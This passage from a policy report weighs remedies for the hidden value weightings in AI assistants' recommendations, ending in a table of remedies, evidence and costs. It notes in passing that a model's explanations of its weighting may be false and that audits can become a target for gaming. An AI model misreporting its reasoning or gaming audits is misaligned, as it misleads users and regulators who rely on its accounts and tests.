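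A duty to disclose parameters also works only if somebody knows them. A platform's engineers can look up much of what goes into their ranking formula, but nobody at an AI company wrote down how much weight its model gives a sea view. To comply meaningfully, the company would have to estimate these trade-offs from the model's choices, as outside researchers do, and repeat the tests for each release. Legal disclosure would therefore depend on the same tests as a voluntary audit, though a regulator could require them.

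The table compares the remedies by the link they act on, the evidence for them and their main cost.

| Remedy | Link it acts on | Strength of evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for priorities | The default itself | Moderate: stated priorities usually change the advice, but some models use them poorly | Users' time, and questions that frame the answer |
| Showing the weighting | Whether people follow the advice | Weak: people followed rankings whose weights were public | Longer answers, and explanations that may be false |
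| Varying near-equal answers | Choices becoming alike | Moderate for scarce places, mainly from simulations | Worse advice for some users when supply is plentiful |
| Combining models | The default itself | Moderate for accuracy, none for variety of priorities | Everyone still gets one answer |
| Pluralistic training and written policies | The default, and what later models inherit | Weak: mostly stated aims | One company decides for everyone |
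| Public audits | How institutions respond, and what later models inherit | Strong that tests can detect defaults, weak that developers will act | Repeated testing, and a target for gaming |
| Legal disclosure | Whether people follow, and how institutions respond | Weak for assistants | Compliance work, with uncertain coverage |
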